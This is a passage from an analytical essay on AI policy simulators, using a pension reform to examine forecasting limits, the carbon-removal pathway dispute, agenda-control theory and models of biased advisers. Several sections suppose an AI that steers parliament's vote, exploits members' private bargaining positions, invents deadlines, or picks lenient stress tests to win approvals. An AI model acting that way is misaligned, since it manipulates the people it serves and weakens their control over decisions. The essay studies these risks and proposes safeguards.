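An AI might well forecast growth better than either economist did, but better forecasts can't settle δ, which depends on how much we owe people who haven't been born yet. Nordhaus's approach has the advantage of using real data, and it prevents governments from funding projects that would leave future people worse off than an ordinary investment would. However, market returns come from people's decisions about their own money, and using those returns to decide what to leave to others is also an ethical choice. The same choice affects pensions, because a high discount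 rate makes it look cheap to borrow now and let later generations repay.

### The climate pathway that depended on carbon removal

A dispute among climate experts shows how such judgements can survive careful checking. In 2006 the IPCC left the development of new scenarios to outside researchers. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, explain that it wanted to stay independent by assessing scenarios rather than producing them. In September 2007 more than 130 people met in the Netherlands to choose the four pathways that climate modellers around the world would use. Each pathway had a target, in watts per square metre (W/m2), for radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity traps in the climate system.

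Moss and Elgizouli (2009) record in *Report from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium Expert Group regarding RCP3-PD* that the meeting left open only whether the lowest pathway should reach 2.9 or 2.6 W/m2 by 2100. The team behind the IMAGE model had produced both. Other teams had published results similar to the higher one, but none had reproduced the lower one, which the IMAGE team itself warned was exploratory. Both pathways assumed steep emission cuts over the next few decades. The lower one also assumed a huge expansion of BECCS, with large areas of land used for fuel crops.

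The choice between the 2.6 and 2.9 watts/m2 pathways mattered more for politics than for physics. Climate modellers expected the two to give almost indistinguishable results, according to Weyant, Azar and colleagues (2009), in *Report of 2.6 Versus 2.9 Watts/m2 RCPP Evaluation Panel*. But the estimated chance of keeping warming below 2°C was about 50% for the higher pathway and between 50% and 95% for the lower one.

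The IPCC's rule is to be relevant to policy but never to prescribe it. The climate scientists Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare argued, with others, that leaving out the lower pathway would break this rule, because scientists and politicians would then stop considering that future and the policies that lead to it. They were right that leaving it out wasn't neutral, since a government that wanted to aim below 2.9 would have had no standard climate simulations to work from. But governments could easily take the pathway's inclusion as a sign that experts thought it achievable, so including it wasn't neutral either.

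The modellers' consortium appointed a panel of eight experts to settle the matter with two tests. The pathway had to be technically sound, with sensible assumptions, logic and calculations. It also had to be replicable, meaning that the IMAGE team could reproduce it with its latest model and at least two other teams could produce something similar. Four models passed. Every run relied on large-scale BECCS, and in a supporting study, two of the models could reach 2.9 without it but not 2.6.

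The instructions for the test had encouraged this. Weyant and colleagues report that the teams were to include bioenergy and carbon capture but to avoid "non-traditional assumptions" such as geoengineering, dramatic changes in diet or severe economic collapse. The teams could therefore assume the use of a technology that nobody had used on anything like the required scale, but not a big change in what people eat. There may have been good reasons for this, but it was a judgement about which kinds of change societies will accept, and all four models shared it.

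The panel unanimously recommended the pathway, on condition that anyone who used it also described the technological and institutional changes it would need. It distinguished between a pathway that is possible with the right technology and one that people would accept and pay for. It also asked whether energy crops might take land from food production in poor countries. The committee that organized the meeting confirmed the pathway in April 2009 but made no judgement on the panel's other conclusions.

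Beck and Mahony argue that the pathway made the 2°C target look feasible, helped to justify the Paris Agreement of 2015 and made BECCS a serious political option. The pathway's own effect is hard to judge, because the European Community had already reaffirmed the 2°C goal in 2005. But reliance on carbon removal certainly spread. Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One* reports that, in a 2015 count by the climate scientist Kevin Anderson, 344 of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying within 2°C assumed large-scale negative emissions. The other 56 had global emissions peaking in 2010, which did not happen.

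Very little of this capacity exists. IETA's *Bioenergy with Carbon Capture and Storage (BECCS)* (2026), a briefing from an industry association, lists twelve operating projects in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands that can together capture about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Smith and colleagues count what plants actually removed, leaving out those that use the gas to extract oil, and find 0.51 million tonnes in 2025, all at three American plants. Scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had BECCS removing an average of 550 billion tonnes in the second half of the century, according to *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (2021). That is 11 billion tonnes a year, or about 3,700 times the capacity that IETA lists.

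This doesn't prove the pathway is impossible. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) finds that new removal methods as a group have been growing by about 40% a year, and at that rate BECCS could grow 3,700-fold in about 24 years. But BECCS removed less in 2025 than in 2023, mainly because an Illinois plant paused its injections. Local opposition has also held up a pipeline meant to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest. Tests of logic and replication could not have predicted that kind of obstacle.

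Reviewers of the 2018 report raised such doubts. *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* examines 717 review comments that mention BECCS. The report's authors made many of the requested changes but deflected some of the most basic criticism, sometimes saying that addressing it would be policy-prescriptive. In 2007, the rule against being policy-prescriptive had been an argument for including the pathway.

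### What AI simulators can do

AI can already do several parts of this work. An early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, and learned how to earn more, while another AI learned to set their taxes. The tax rates it chose improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a leading formula from tax economics. But the economy was invented and very small, so the result is weak evidence about real taxpayers.

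Language models made it possible to simulate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI agent to represent each of them. The agents reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But survey answers are easier to predict than when someone would retire under a law that doesn't exist yet.

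The policy simulator that Barnett and colleagues built in 2026 needs a model that rates stories as the public would. On a test set of 18 stories, the model's ratings correlated with those of 109 people at 0.79 for how severe the harm was, 0.71 for how many people it affected and 0.62 for how plausible the story was, where 1 would be a perfect match. These are good results, given that individual raters in an earlier sample had hardly agreed with one another. But they only show that the model can predict how harmful people will think a story is, not how much harm would actually occur. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they would use the simulator only to find policies that deserve closer study.

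AI agents can also make the decisions inside a simulation. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, a language model plays a mayor who tightens or relaxes restrictions on businesses each week. It reacted to rising cases much as people do. Giving it a short explanation of how epidemics feed on themselves cut total cases by about a third. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the causal explanation the model is given, which someone has to write. Fewer cases also don't necessarily mean a better policy, because people lose income under restrictions.

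Forecasting tournaments are a tougher test because forecasts are checked against real events. The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 and judged the best AI forecasters and the best humans too close to tell apart. AI was perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else. In a leading tournament that spring of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. At the rate AI was improving, it would be well ahead of the best humans within a year.

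AI forecasts are also fast and cheap. One system took five minutes and 8 dollars to estimate the chance that a new project would halve the number of colds by 2040. At that price, parliament could have a separate forecast for each of its 10,000 packages for 80,000 dollars, while a team of human experts would need weeks for a single one. This is a strong argument for the simulate-and-execute arrangement. The main weakness is that tournament questions mostly concern events in the near future. Astral Codex Ten found much less evidence on long-term changes to a whole society, such as a pension reform.

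### The forecasts that nobody can score

Even if the model has an excellent record on such questions, parliament can check only the forecast for the one package it carries out, and never learns whether the forecasts for the other 9,999 were right.

Suppose package A would leave 9% of pensioners in poverty and package B 7%. The AI correctly predicts 9% for A but wrongly predicts 11% for B. Parliament adopts A and the poverty rate turns out to be 9%, so the AI gets a perfect score for accuracy and nobody finds out that B would have been better.

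The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the AI had wrongly predicted 5% for B, parliament would have adopted it and been disappointed. Overly hopeful forecasts are therefore corrected much more often than overly gloomy ones. This imbalance can arise without any intent to deceive. If engineers keep retraining the AI on the results of adopted policies, it will get better at predicting the kinds of policy parliaments choose and learn much less about the kinds they reject.

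Robin Hanson's betting markets have the same gap, because bets on a rejected policy never pay out. People can at least ask an AI to predict a policy's effects alone, and one forecasting company added this feature in 2026. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that nobody has a firm way to grade the answers afterwards.

Researchers can partly remedy this by testing the AI on old reforms, although it may already have read how they turned out, or by comparing countries that made different choices. Governments can also run trials, such as giving older jobseekers different kinds of help in different regions. These trials would improve the estimate of how many older people find work, one of the most important parameters, but they can't show what a different retirement age would have done to the same generation over forty years. Even an accurate forecast for the adopted package is weak evidence that the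 model is right if the system that made the forecast also carries out the policy and can help make it come true.

### Would several models expose the judgements?

A natural response is to build several independent models and publish all their assumptions. This worked with Stern and Nordhaus, who published their parameters, so anyone can see why they disagreed and try other values. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map of policy routes would also be much more useful if different teams drew it.

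Comparison works especially well when the methods really differ. In three models reported by Smith and colleagues, new forests remove between 1,800 and 2,600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with an average of 2,200 million. A largely separate method, based on national greenhouse gas inventories, gave about 2,100 million. This close agreement is a good reason to trust the global total. The three models differed more over China and the European Union, so readers know to treat those figures with caution.

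Agreement means much less if the models share their mistakes. Suppose each of n models has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging four models with fully independent errors halves the error of a single model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average still has 84% of a single model's error, and even a thousand models would only bring that down to 77%. The four climate models all followed the same instructions about BECCS, so their agreement was poor evidence that the world could build it. Rival language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well have similar blind spots. When Barnett and colleagues repeated their ratings with models from another company, the raw scores changed but the predicted reductions in harm did not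 differ significantly. The estimates may be robust, or the models may share a bias.

Published assumptions also help only if people see them. Beck and Mahony note that modellers often explain the limits of their work clearly, but the explanation doesn't reach the people who use the results. A senior IPCC scientist, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, admitted that earlier pathways had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". The IPCC then tried to make the assumptions clearer and the data easier to get.

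A better use of several models is to test whether each can reach the target without the assumption that the others depend on most. Governments learned more from the two climate models that failed to reach 2.6 W/m2 without BECCS than from the four that succeeded with it. Modellers later found a few ways to stay within 2°C with little or no carbon removal, at a much higher cost. Politicians can debate whether to pay that cost only if they know the option exists.

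Parliament could do the same with pensions, asking which package would be best if half the older workers failed to find jobs, or how the ranking changes between discount rates of 1.4% and 5.5%. An AI can run these tests quickly, so the time they take is no reason to leave them out. Members should be able to order the tests from a team that is independent of the AI's developer and can change the model itself, because changing the parameters alone won't reveal a wrong boundary or a missing causal link.

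## Selecting the options that people vote on

Once the AI has forecasts for all 10,000 pension packages, it has to choose the four that parliament will see. This gives it agenda control, meaning power over which options come to a vote, in what order and against what default. Economists and political scientists have studied agenda control since the 1970s, mostly in school districts, committees and legislatures. In several of their models, the person who sets the agenda has no vote, just as the AI has none.

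### One proposal and a default

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will accept. This official, called the setter, makes one proposal. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a default already fixed by law.

Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. Let v be the ideal of the median voter, who stands in the middle when voters line up from the lowest ideal to the highest, and let r be the default. If the median voter minds spending 10 too much exactly as much as spending 10 too little, she will accept any budget that is no further from v than r is. When the default is below her ideal, the largest budget that can pass is therefore

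v + (v − r) = 2v − r

With v = 100 and r = 60, the setter can get 140. A majority would have preferred 100, but nobody offered them 100.

A worse default helps the setter. At r = 20 the limit rises to 180, while at r = 100 the setter can't raise spending at all. Oddly, Romer and Rosenthal conclude, most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because the guaranteed money raises the default and weakens the threat behind the proposal.

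Oregon's school districts fitted the model closely. Voters had to approve any budget above a legal limit, which was roughly a base figure tied to the district's spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year. By 1971 the limit was about 25 times the base, but in many districts this was still too little to run the schools. A few districts closed their schools for months after voters said no. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. Voters passed the first proposal in 69 districts, while 25 districts needed a second vote, 13 a third and four a fourth. The pattern of proposals and votes supported the model. Setters also gained because voters underestimated how much money the state was already giving their schools. There was no sign that setters learned about voters from a failed vote.

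From 1987 to 1990, Oregon raised the default to at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, reports that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Other things may have changed in those years, but comparing Oregon under two rules is more convincing than comparing districts that always differed.

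Not every setter uses this power. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps superintendents in small districts are more reluctant to overcharge voters they meet in daily life.

In the pension example, contributions of 160 billion are enough to pay eight million pensioners 20,000 each. Suppose that by law pensions drop to this level unless parliament passes a reform, and that the median member wants 21,500. A setter who favours generous pensions could then win a vote for 23,000, which would mean borrowing 24 billion a year. If the law instead keeps pensions at 22,000 until parliament decides otherwise, no higher figure can pass, because the default is already more than the median member wants. Parliament should therefore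 write the default itself, before the AI draws up the shortlist.

### Several votes in a row

The setter in this model makes a single offer. When there are several votes, their order can matter as much as their content. Suppose a third of the members rank the three pension reforms in the order contributions, pension cut, later retirement. Another third prefer the pension cut, then later retirement, then contributions. The rest prefer later retirement, then contributions, then the pension cut. In a vote between two reforms, higher contributions beat the pension cut, the pension cut beats later retirement, and later retirement beats higher contributions. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three win by holding it back while the other two compete, then putting it against the winner.

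In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies differ in two or more ways, majority preferences almost always contain such cycles, and that these connect every policy to every other. A setter can therefore find a chain of votes that leads from any starting point to any result, even one that nearly everyone dislikes. But McKelvey assumed that voters compare each proposal only with the current default and ignore what might come next.

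Later work suggested that far-sighted voters were much safer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that this safety depends on the setter having to fix all the proposals in advance. In their model, the setter instead chooses each proposal after seeing the last result. A winning proposal becomes the new default, and after a known number of rounds the current default becomes law.

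They illustrate this with four policies and three voters, here called Anna, Ben and Carla. The current law is z, which the setter likes least.

| Person | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Anna | z, w, x, y |
| Ben | x, y, z, w |
| Carla | y, z, w, x |

If the voters don't look ahead, the setter can get w in three votes. Ben and Carla prefer y to z, so y passes. Anna and Ben prefer x to y, so x passes next. Anna and Carla prefer w to x, so w passes last, although all three voters prefer z to w.

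Now suppose the voters do look ahead. If x is the default in the last round, w beats it. One round earlier, with y as the default, the setter proposes x. If x passes, w will replace it. If x fails, the setter will propose it again in the last round, where it beats y. The voters are therefore choosing between w and x. The first round works the same way.

| Round | Default | Proposal | Final law if it passes | Final law if it fails | Votes in favour |
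|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | Anna and Carla |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | Anna and Carla |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | Anna and Carla |

In the first round, Anna is right to vote to replace her favourite policy with her least favourite, because defending z would only lead to x. The three could agree to hold out for z, but the agreement would collapse in the last round, when the setter would propose y, which Ben and Carla both prefer to z.

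If the setter had to publish the whole agenda in advance, the best outcome she could get would be x, by proposing x first and y second. Voters would accept x because rejecting it would lead to y, which Anna and Ben like less. She can get w instead of x only because she can react to each vote.

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Their general theorem covers cases where nobody is indifferent between any two policies and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. In these cases, the setter gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. The proof repeats the reasoning in the table. In each round, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that would beat the default, and the voters who gain from the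 final result pass it. Changing the procedure does little to limit the setter's power. For example, the result is the same if a successful proposal ends the debate at once.

### Why the pension reform is vulnerable

Ali and colleagues show that with three or more dimensions, a decision is almost always manipulable if people judge each policy by its distance from their own ideal. Because of the budget identity, a pension package has three free dimensions, just enough for the theorem to apply.

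This is because any package other than the setter's favourite can be changed slightly in ways that leave her about as satisfied as before, such as by making the retirement age a little later and pensions a little higher. In three dimensions these changes form a plane, so they can go in many directions. Members disagree about which direction is best, but unless their ideals are arranged in a very particular way, more than half of them will like at least one. The setter can move the package a little in that direction and add an even smaller shift towards her favourite, which leaves both her and that majority better off than before. She can't do this when only one thing is up for decision, because every small change then moves the package either towards her favourite or away from it.

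This works even if the members nearly agree with each other and the setter wants something far from what any of them want. But it may take many rounds. With 10,000 packages, the simplest version of the theorem guarantees the setter's exact favourite only after 9,999 votes. A setter who will settle for something close to her favourite needs far fewer, though Ali and colleagues give no general number. A parliament that votes only twice on pensions is at less risk than the theorem suggests.

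A setter who can move money freely between groups can get the outcome she wants in three rounds. Suppose three groups of pensioners, each with one vote, receive 30 billion each, and the setter wants the money for something else. She proposes to take the first group's 30 billion and give the other two a token sum, and those two agree. In the next vote she takes the second group's money with the support of the first and third, and in the last vote she takes the third group's. This happens even if the groups look ahead to the later votes. The result is the same in three rounds under any majority rule that requires at most two thirds of the votes.

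Parliament could protect itself by voting on retirement age, contributions and pensions separately, and letting borrowing make up the difference. When members vote on a single dimension, the setter can't move the outcome past the point where the median member would rather keep the default. Ali and colleagues note that setters gain from bundling issues together, even issues that seemed settled. But members may accept a later retirement age only if contributions stay low, and separate votes make that bargain hard to strike. Party discipline also offers some protection. A governing party with a solid majority acts like a single voter, so the setter can go only as far as that party will accept.

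### A flying club, committees and tokens

The first well-known test of agenda control took place in a flying club. Charles Plott and Michael Levine, both members, shaped the agenda for the single meeting at which the club would decide by majority vote which aircraft to own. They write in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine arranged the questions so that each vote eliminated a group of fleets, and the club chose the fleet they had aimed for.

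The result at one club meeting could have been luck, so Plott and Levine tested the idea in the laboratory. Committees of volunteers, who earned different amounts depending on which option won, eliminated options step by step under agendas the researchers had designed. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone was enough to control the decision within a range of circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range was.

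Committee members had hardly been allowed to talk, which was an obvious weakness because people who can talk might notice the agenda's influence and agree to resist it. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore ran an experiment that made discussion easy. Several theories and some earlier results had suggested that discussion would weaken the agenda's effect, but the agenda remained the predominant influence on the outcome.

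Letting people talk before a vote can even increase the share that the proposer keeps. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of five students divide 250 tokens. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, and it passed if three of the five accepted it. After a rejection, the pot shrank by a fifth and the group drew again for a proposer. In theory, the proposer should keep 170 tokens and give two members 40 each for their votes. In the last five of fifteen sessions, proposers kept an average of 110 tokens when they could not communicate with the others, and 144 when everyone could chat before the proposal.

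The chat logs show that proposers kept more with chat because members told them, nearly always in private, how little they would accept for their vote, and then undercut each other. Fewer than one in twenty members were still arguing for fairness by the end. More practice did not have the same effect, since proposers who played thirty sessions without chat still kept only about 105 in the second half.

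This is a warning about letting an AI interview each member privately. The interviews help it offer packages that members will like, but they also show it the least that each member would settle for. It could use this to build a majority while giving its members as little as possible. Publishing the interviews would make that harder to hide, and a stricter voting rule might also help. *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) found the reverse effect when all members of a group had to agree, with chat leading to equal shares and no advantage for the proposer. A parliament can hardly require unanimity, though, because any one member could then block a reform and keep the default.

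### What the setter needs

The Oregon case, the flying club and the theorem all involve someone who wants a particular outcome. The theorem also depends on a deadline and a setter who alone can make proposals. Parliament can try to remove each of these conditions.

Without a deadline, the setter in the example can move the law from z to y but no further. Ben and Carla would refuse to replace y with x, because they know the setter would then replace x with w, which they both like less than y. Ali and colleagues find that a setter does best with several rounds but not an unlimited number. She may therefore gain from inventing a deadline, for example by creating a crisis or tying the issue to an annual budget. If a pension AI reports that parliament must choose by March, members should ask another source whether anything irreversible happens in April.

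Sole power to propose options matters just as much, and letting others propose too may not reduce it by much. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied a legislature whose members take turns making proposals and vote on each one immediately. When policies mainly distribute benefits and enough members get a turn, whoever makes the last proposal is effectively a dictator. Under these conditions, if a parliament let every member add a package but gave the AI the final turn, perhaps to tidy up the result, the AI would keep most of its power.

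The theorem's remaining condition is that the setter has preferences. An AI can meet this condition without humanlike desires, because the theorem requires only that the setter rank outcomes consistently and make proposals that aim for the top of that ranking. An AI with a scoring formula has a ranking. If its instructions are to get the highest-scoring package adopted, or if its training rewarded it when parliament adopted such packages, it has what it needs to behave like a setter. This is true whether the formula came from parliament, a minister or the developer.

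An AI that steers the vote towards the highest-scoring package takes away members' chance to reject it, even if parliament chose the formula and the package best meets parliament's own aims. Small changes in the weights were enough to change the best pension reform, and members who voted for one set of weights in January may find in June that they dislike the package that results. It is safer to instruct the AI to forecast and display packages without trying to get any of them passed.

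### When the AI has no favourite

An AI that follows this instruction perfectly still has to reduce 10,000 packages to four, and it can do this badly without meaning to. The simplest method is to show the four with the highest scores. But each package has up to 26 close neighbours, which differ from it by at most one step in each of retirement age, contributions and pensions. If one package scores very well, its neighbours probably do too, so parliament may get four versions of the same idea. A better shortlist would contain the best package under each of four sets of weights. Members who care most about young workers, poor pensioners or people in heavy jobs would then each have an option that suits their priorities.

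Uneven search is harder to notice. Suppose one package in ten protects people in heavy manual work, and the AI draws its four at random from packages that all meet parliament's aims. The chance that at least one of the four protects them is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Suppose the search finds these packages only half as often as the others, perhaps because they need an extra rule about occupations that the program seldom tries. They then make up about 5% of what it finds, and the chance that a shortlist includes one falls to 19%. No single shortlist would look suspicious, but in a hundred decisions parliament would see such an option about 19 times instead of 34. Manual workers would lose out even though nobody decided that they should.

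The search may also leave out a whole type of policy. If the program varies only retirement age, contributions, pensions and borrowing, it will never produce an option that funds pensions with a property tax. Human drafters have the same limits. Barnett and colleagues also ruled out some actions before their search began, but they disclosed this and gave reasons, whereas an AI's omissions may not be listed anywhere.

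Governments have already begun to use AI for this kind of work.

- **United Arab Emirates:** In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write laws, follow their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.
- **United States, deregulation:** The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk's former cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had built a tool to sort through some 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those that agencies could repeal. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules.
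- **United States, transport:** *ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft safety rules with Google's Gemini model.

Officials still review the results in all three cases. They can easily correct a bad sentence in a draft because they can see it. Correcting a selection is much harder, because a reviewer who reads a list of rules to repeal doesn't see the rules the tool left out. The deregulation tool therefore has more agenda power than a program that drafts a rule officials have already decided to write, even if the drafting program produces far more text.

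To check whether the selection decided the outcome, parliament could draw up many shortlists by different reasonable methods and ask members, or a sample of them, to vote on each. If every list leads to a rise in contributions of about two points, the selection made little difference. If some lists lead to higher contributions and others to a later retirement age, whoever chose the shortlist determined which became law. It is less useful to look for a rejected package that would have beaten the winner. When packages differ along three dimensions, almost every package loses to some other, so such a package nearly always exists even if the shortlist was fair.

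### Letting other people add options

The most direct remedy is to end the AI's monopoly on proposals. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, if the setter proposes a budget of 140 and a rival can propose 120, the median voter prefers 120. Someone else can then offer 105, and competition brings the budget down to about 100, the level she wanted.

The Netherlands has done something similar since 1986, when political parties were first able to send their election programmes to the CPB, a government bureau of economic analysts. The parties write the options, and the bureau only assesses them. It estimates what each programme would do to public finances, household incomes and employment, and publishes the results side by side before the election. It compares each programme with the same forecast for unchanged policies and uses the same methods for every party, so a small opposition party gets the same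 treatment as the prime minister's.

This separates simulation from selection, and an AI could extend the arrangement well beyond elections. The CPB needs weeks and can handle only a limited number of programmes, whereas a pension AI could assess a package from any legislator within minutes. Backbenchers who want to challenge the finance ministry's figures now usually have nothing comparable. Legislatures also already have agenda setters. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence, and that interest groups give more money to legislators who control procedure. An AI that forecasts everyone's proposals and selects none of them would spread agenda power more widely than these legislatures do.

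Even when the list of options is open, the models used to assess proposals can influence which ones are put forward. In the Dutch system, the bureau doesn't choose the options, but all the proposals go through one set of models, and parties learn which measures score well. Critics have long complained that parties write their programmes to suit the calculations. If the models can't measure a policy's benefits, the policy gets no credit for them, so a party has less reason to propose it. Using two or three independent models would weaken this effect, as long as they don't share the same gaps.

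Taking part is voluntary, and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the most seats in 2023 without submitting its programme. Voters had no comparable figures for the winning party, which could be seen as a failure, but voluntary participation also means that the bureau can't keep anyone off the ballot. If a parliament accepted only packages with an AI forecast, a refusal or a long delay in producing the forecast would amount to a veto.

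If AI makes it easy for every member, lobby group and citizen to submit a hundred packages, somebody has to cut the list again, and agenda control returns to whoever does it. Parliament could instead use a simple rule, such as giving a forecast and a place in the vote to any package signed by 5% of members. To avoid giving power to the last proposer, members could close the list on a fixed day and rank all the packages at once. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, suits this kind of vote because adding near-copies of a popular option doesn't split its support.

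None of this would stop people from influencing parliament in other ways. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) even finds a trade-off between influence through the agenda and influence through lobbying. It models a committee that adopts one policy at a time, learns from the results and then chooses again. The agenda can't change the committee's decisions if, at every stage, one policy would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Under that same condition, if a lobby gets its favourite policy adopted once, the committee will go on to choose that policy at least as often as it would have otherwise. When the agenda does matter, the lobby's success can backfire, because trying its policy early changes what members learn and may make them less likely to choose it later.

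A pension fund that would profit from one of the packages could therefore gain a lasting advantage by succeeding once, even under a perfectly fair voting procedure. It would not need to influence the shortlist if it could persuade enough members or influence what the AI tells them about the shortlisted packages.

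## Describing the options to those who decide

Members know the four pension packages only from the AI's descriptions. Even when the shortlist is fair and nobody can use agenda control to steer the vote, the AI can still affect the result through the figures, charts and words it uses.

The description also has to leave out nearly everything the simulation produces. The example scheme covers 28 million workers and pensioners. If the simulation records ten facts about each of them in each of forty years, one run of one package produces 11.2 billion figures. A member who read one figure a second for eight hours a day would need more than a thousand years to finish.

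Any shorter version leaves something out. The average pension is 21,000 whether everybody gets 21,000 or half get 26,000 and half get 16,000. A poverty rate for 2060 leaves out people who were poor in 2045 and died before 2060. Wording matters too. "Nine in ten pensioners stay out of poverty" and "800,000 pensioners live in poverty" are both true descriptions of the same result. Economists have two standard models of how much influence an adviser gains from choices like these, one where the adviser can say anything and one where the adviser never lies.

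### A slightly biased adviser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser can send any message without penalty and the decision-maker can't check it. In the simplest version, the adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to choose θ, while the adviser wants them to choose θ + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each wants to minimize the squared distance between the choice and their own ideal, and both know b.

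In the pension example, θ is the rise in contributions, from 0 to 10 percentage points, that parliament would want if it knew everything the AI knows. A bias of 1/20 means that the AI wants a rise half a point larger. If members believed its reports, the AI would overstate θ by half a point. Members would expect this and subtract half a point, so the AI would overstate θ by a whole point, and so on. No exact figure is believable, so the AI can credibly name a range at most.

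At the border between two ranges, the AI must be equally happy with what parliament would do after either message, or it would shift the border. Parliament responds to each range by choosing its midpoint. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, shows that the borders must then satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider by 4b than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to

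N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, the number of ranges N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the AI can send at most three distinct messages.

| Message | Rise that a fully informed parliament would want | Rise that parliament chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 to 1.33 points | 0.67 points |
| Medium | 1.33 to 4.67 points | 3 points |
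| Large | 4.67 to 10 points | 7.33 points |

A bias of half a point makes parliament miss its own ideal by about 1.26 points (root mean square error). With a bias of 2.5 points or more, only one message is left, so members learn nothing.

This is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep the decision, because if parliament let the AI set the rate, the result would be off by half a point every time, which is better than 1.26. But this is a reason to hand over the decision only if members know the AI's bias is small. Without any advice, they could choose a rise of 5 points and be off by 2.89 on average, so letting an AI with a bias of 3 points decide would be worse than ignoring the AI.

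Advice can be more informative when it covers several things at once. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who knows what each is worth to a buyer and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer can't trust the seller's claims about how good either is, but can trust a statement about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both better off. Likewise, an AI that wants parliament to pass a reform, but doesn't care which, has no reason to lie about which of two packages is better, so members could rely on its ranking more than on its praise.

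### An adviser who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must report every finding truthfully but can choose what to investigate.

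With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent:

P(incriminating result) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty, given that result) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A 50% probability of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of the time. Kamenica (2019) stresses in a review of this research that the theory is about people who, like the judge, know how the information arose and reason correctly from it. But she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

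Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, suggested using this model to think about persuasive AI, and it applies easily to pensions. Suppose 100 packages are proposed, and 30 of them are sound, meaning they would keep poverty below the limit parliament has set. Members approve a package if it has at least an even chance of keeping poverty below that limit. The AI's goal is to get approvals, and it chooses which stress test to run. It picks a mild recession, which all 30 sound packages and 30 of the 70 unsound ones survive.

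| Test | Sound packages approved | Unsound packages approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One that reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The AI's mild recession | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Every statement in the AI's report is true, and members even know that the test is lenient. Parliament could protect itself by asking for more certainty. If members approved only packages with a 75% chance of success, the AI would need a test that let through no more than 10 unsound packages, and approvals would fall to 40. Members would be even better protected if they chose the tests themselves and included a severe recession.

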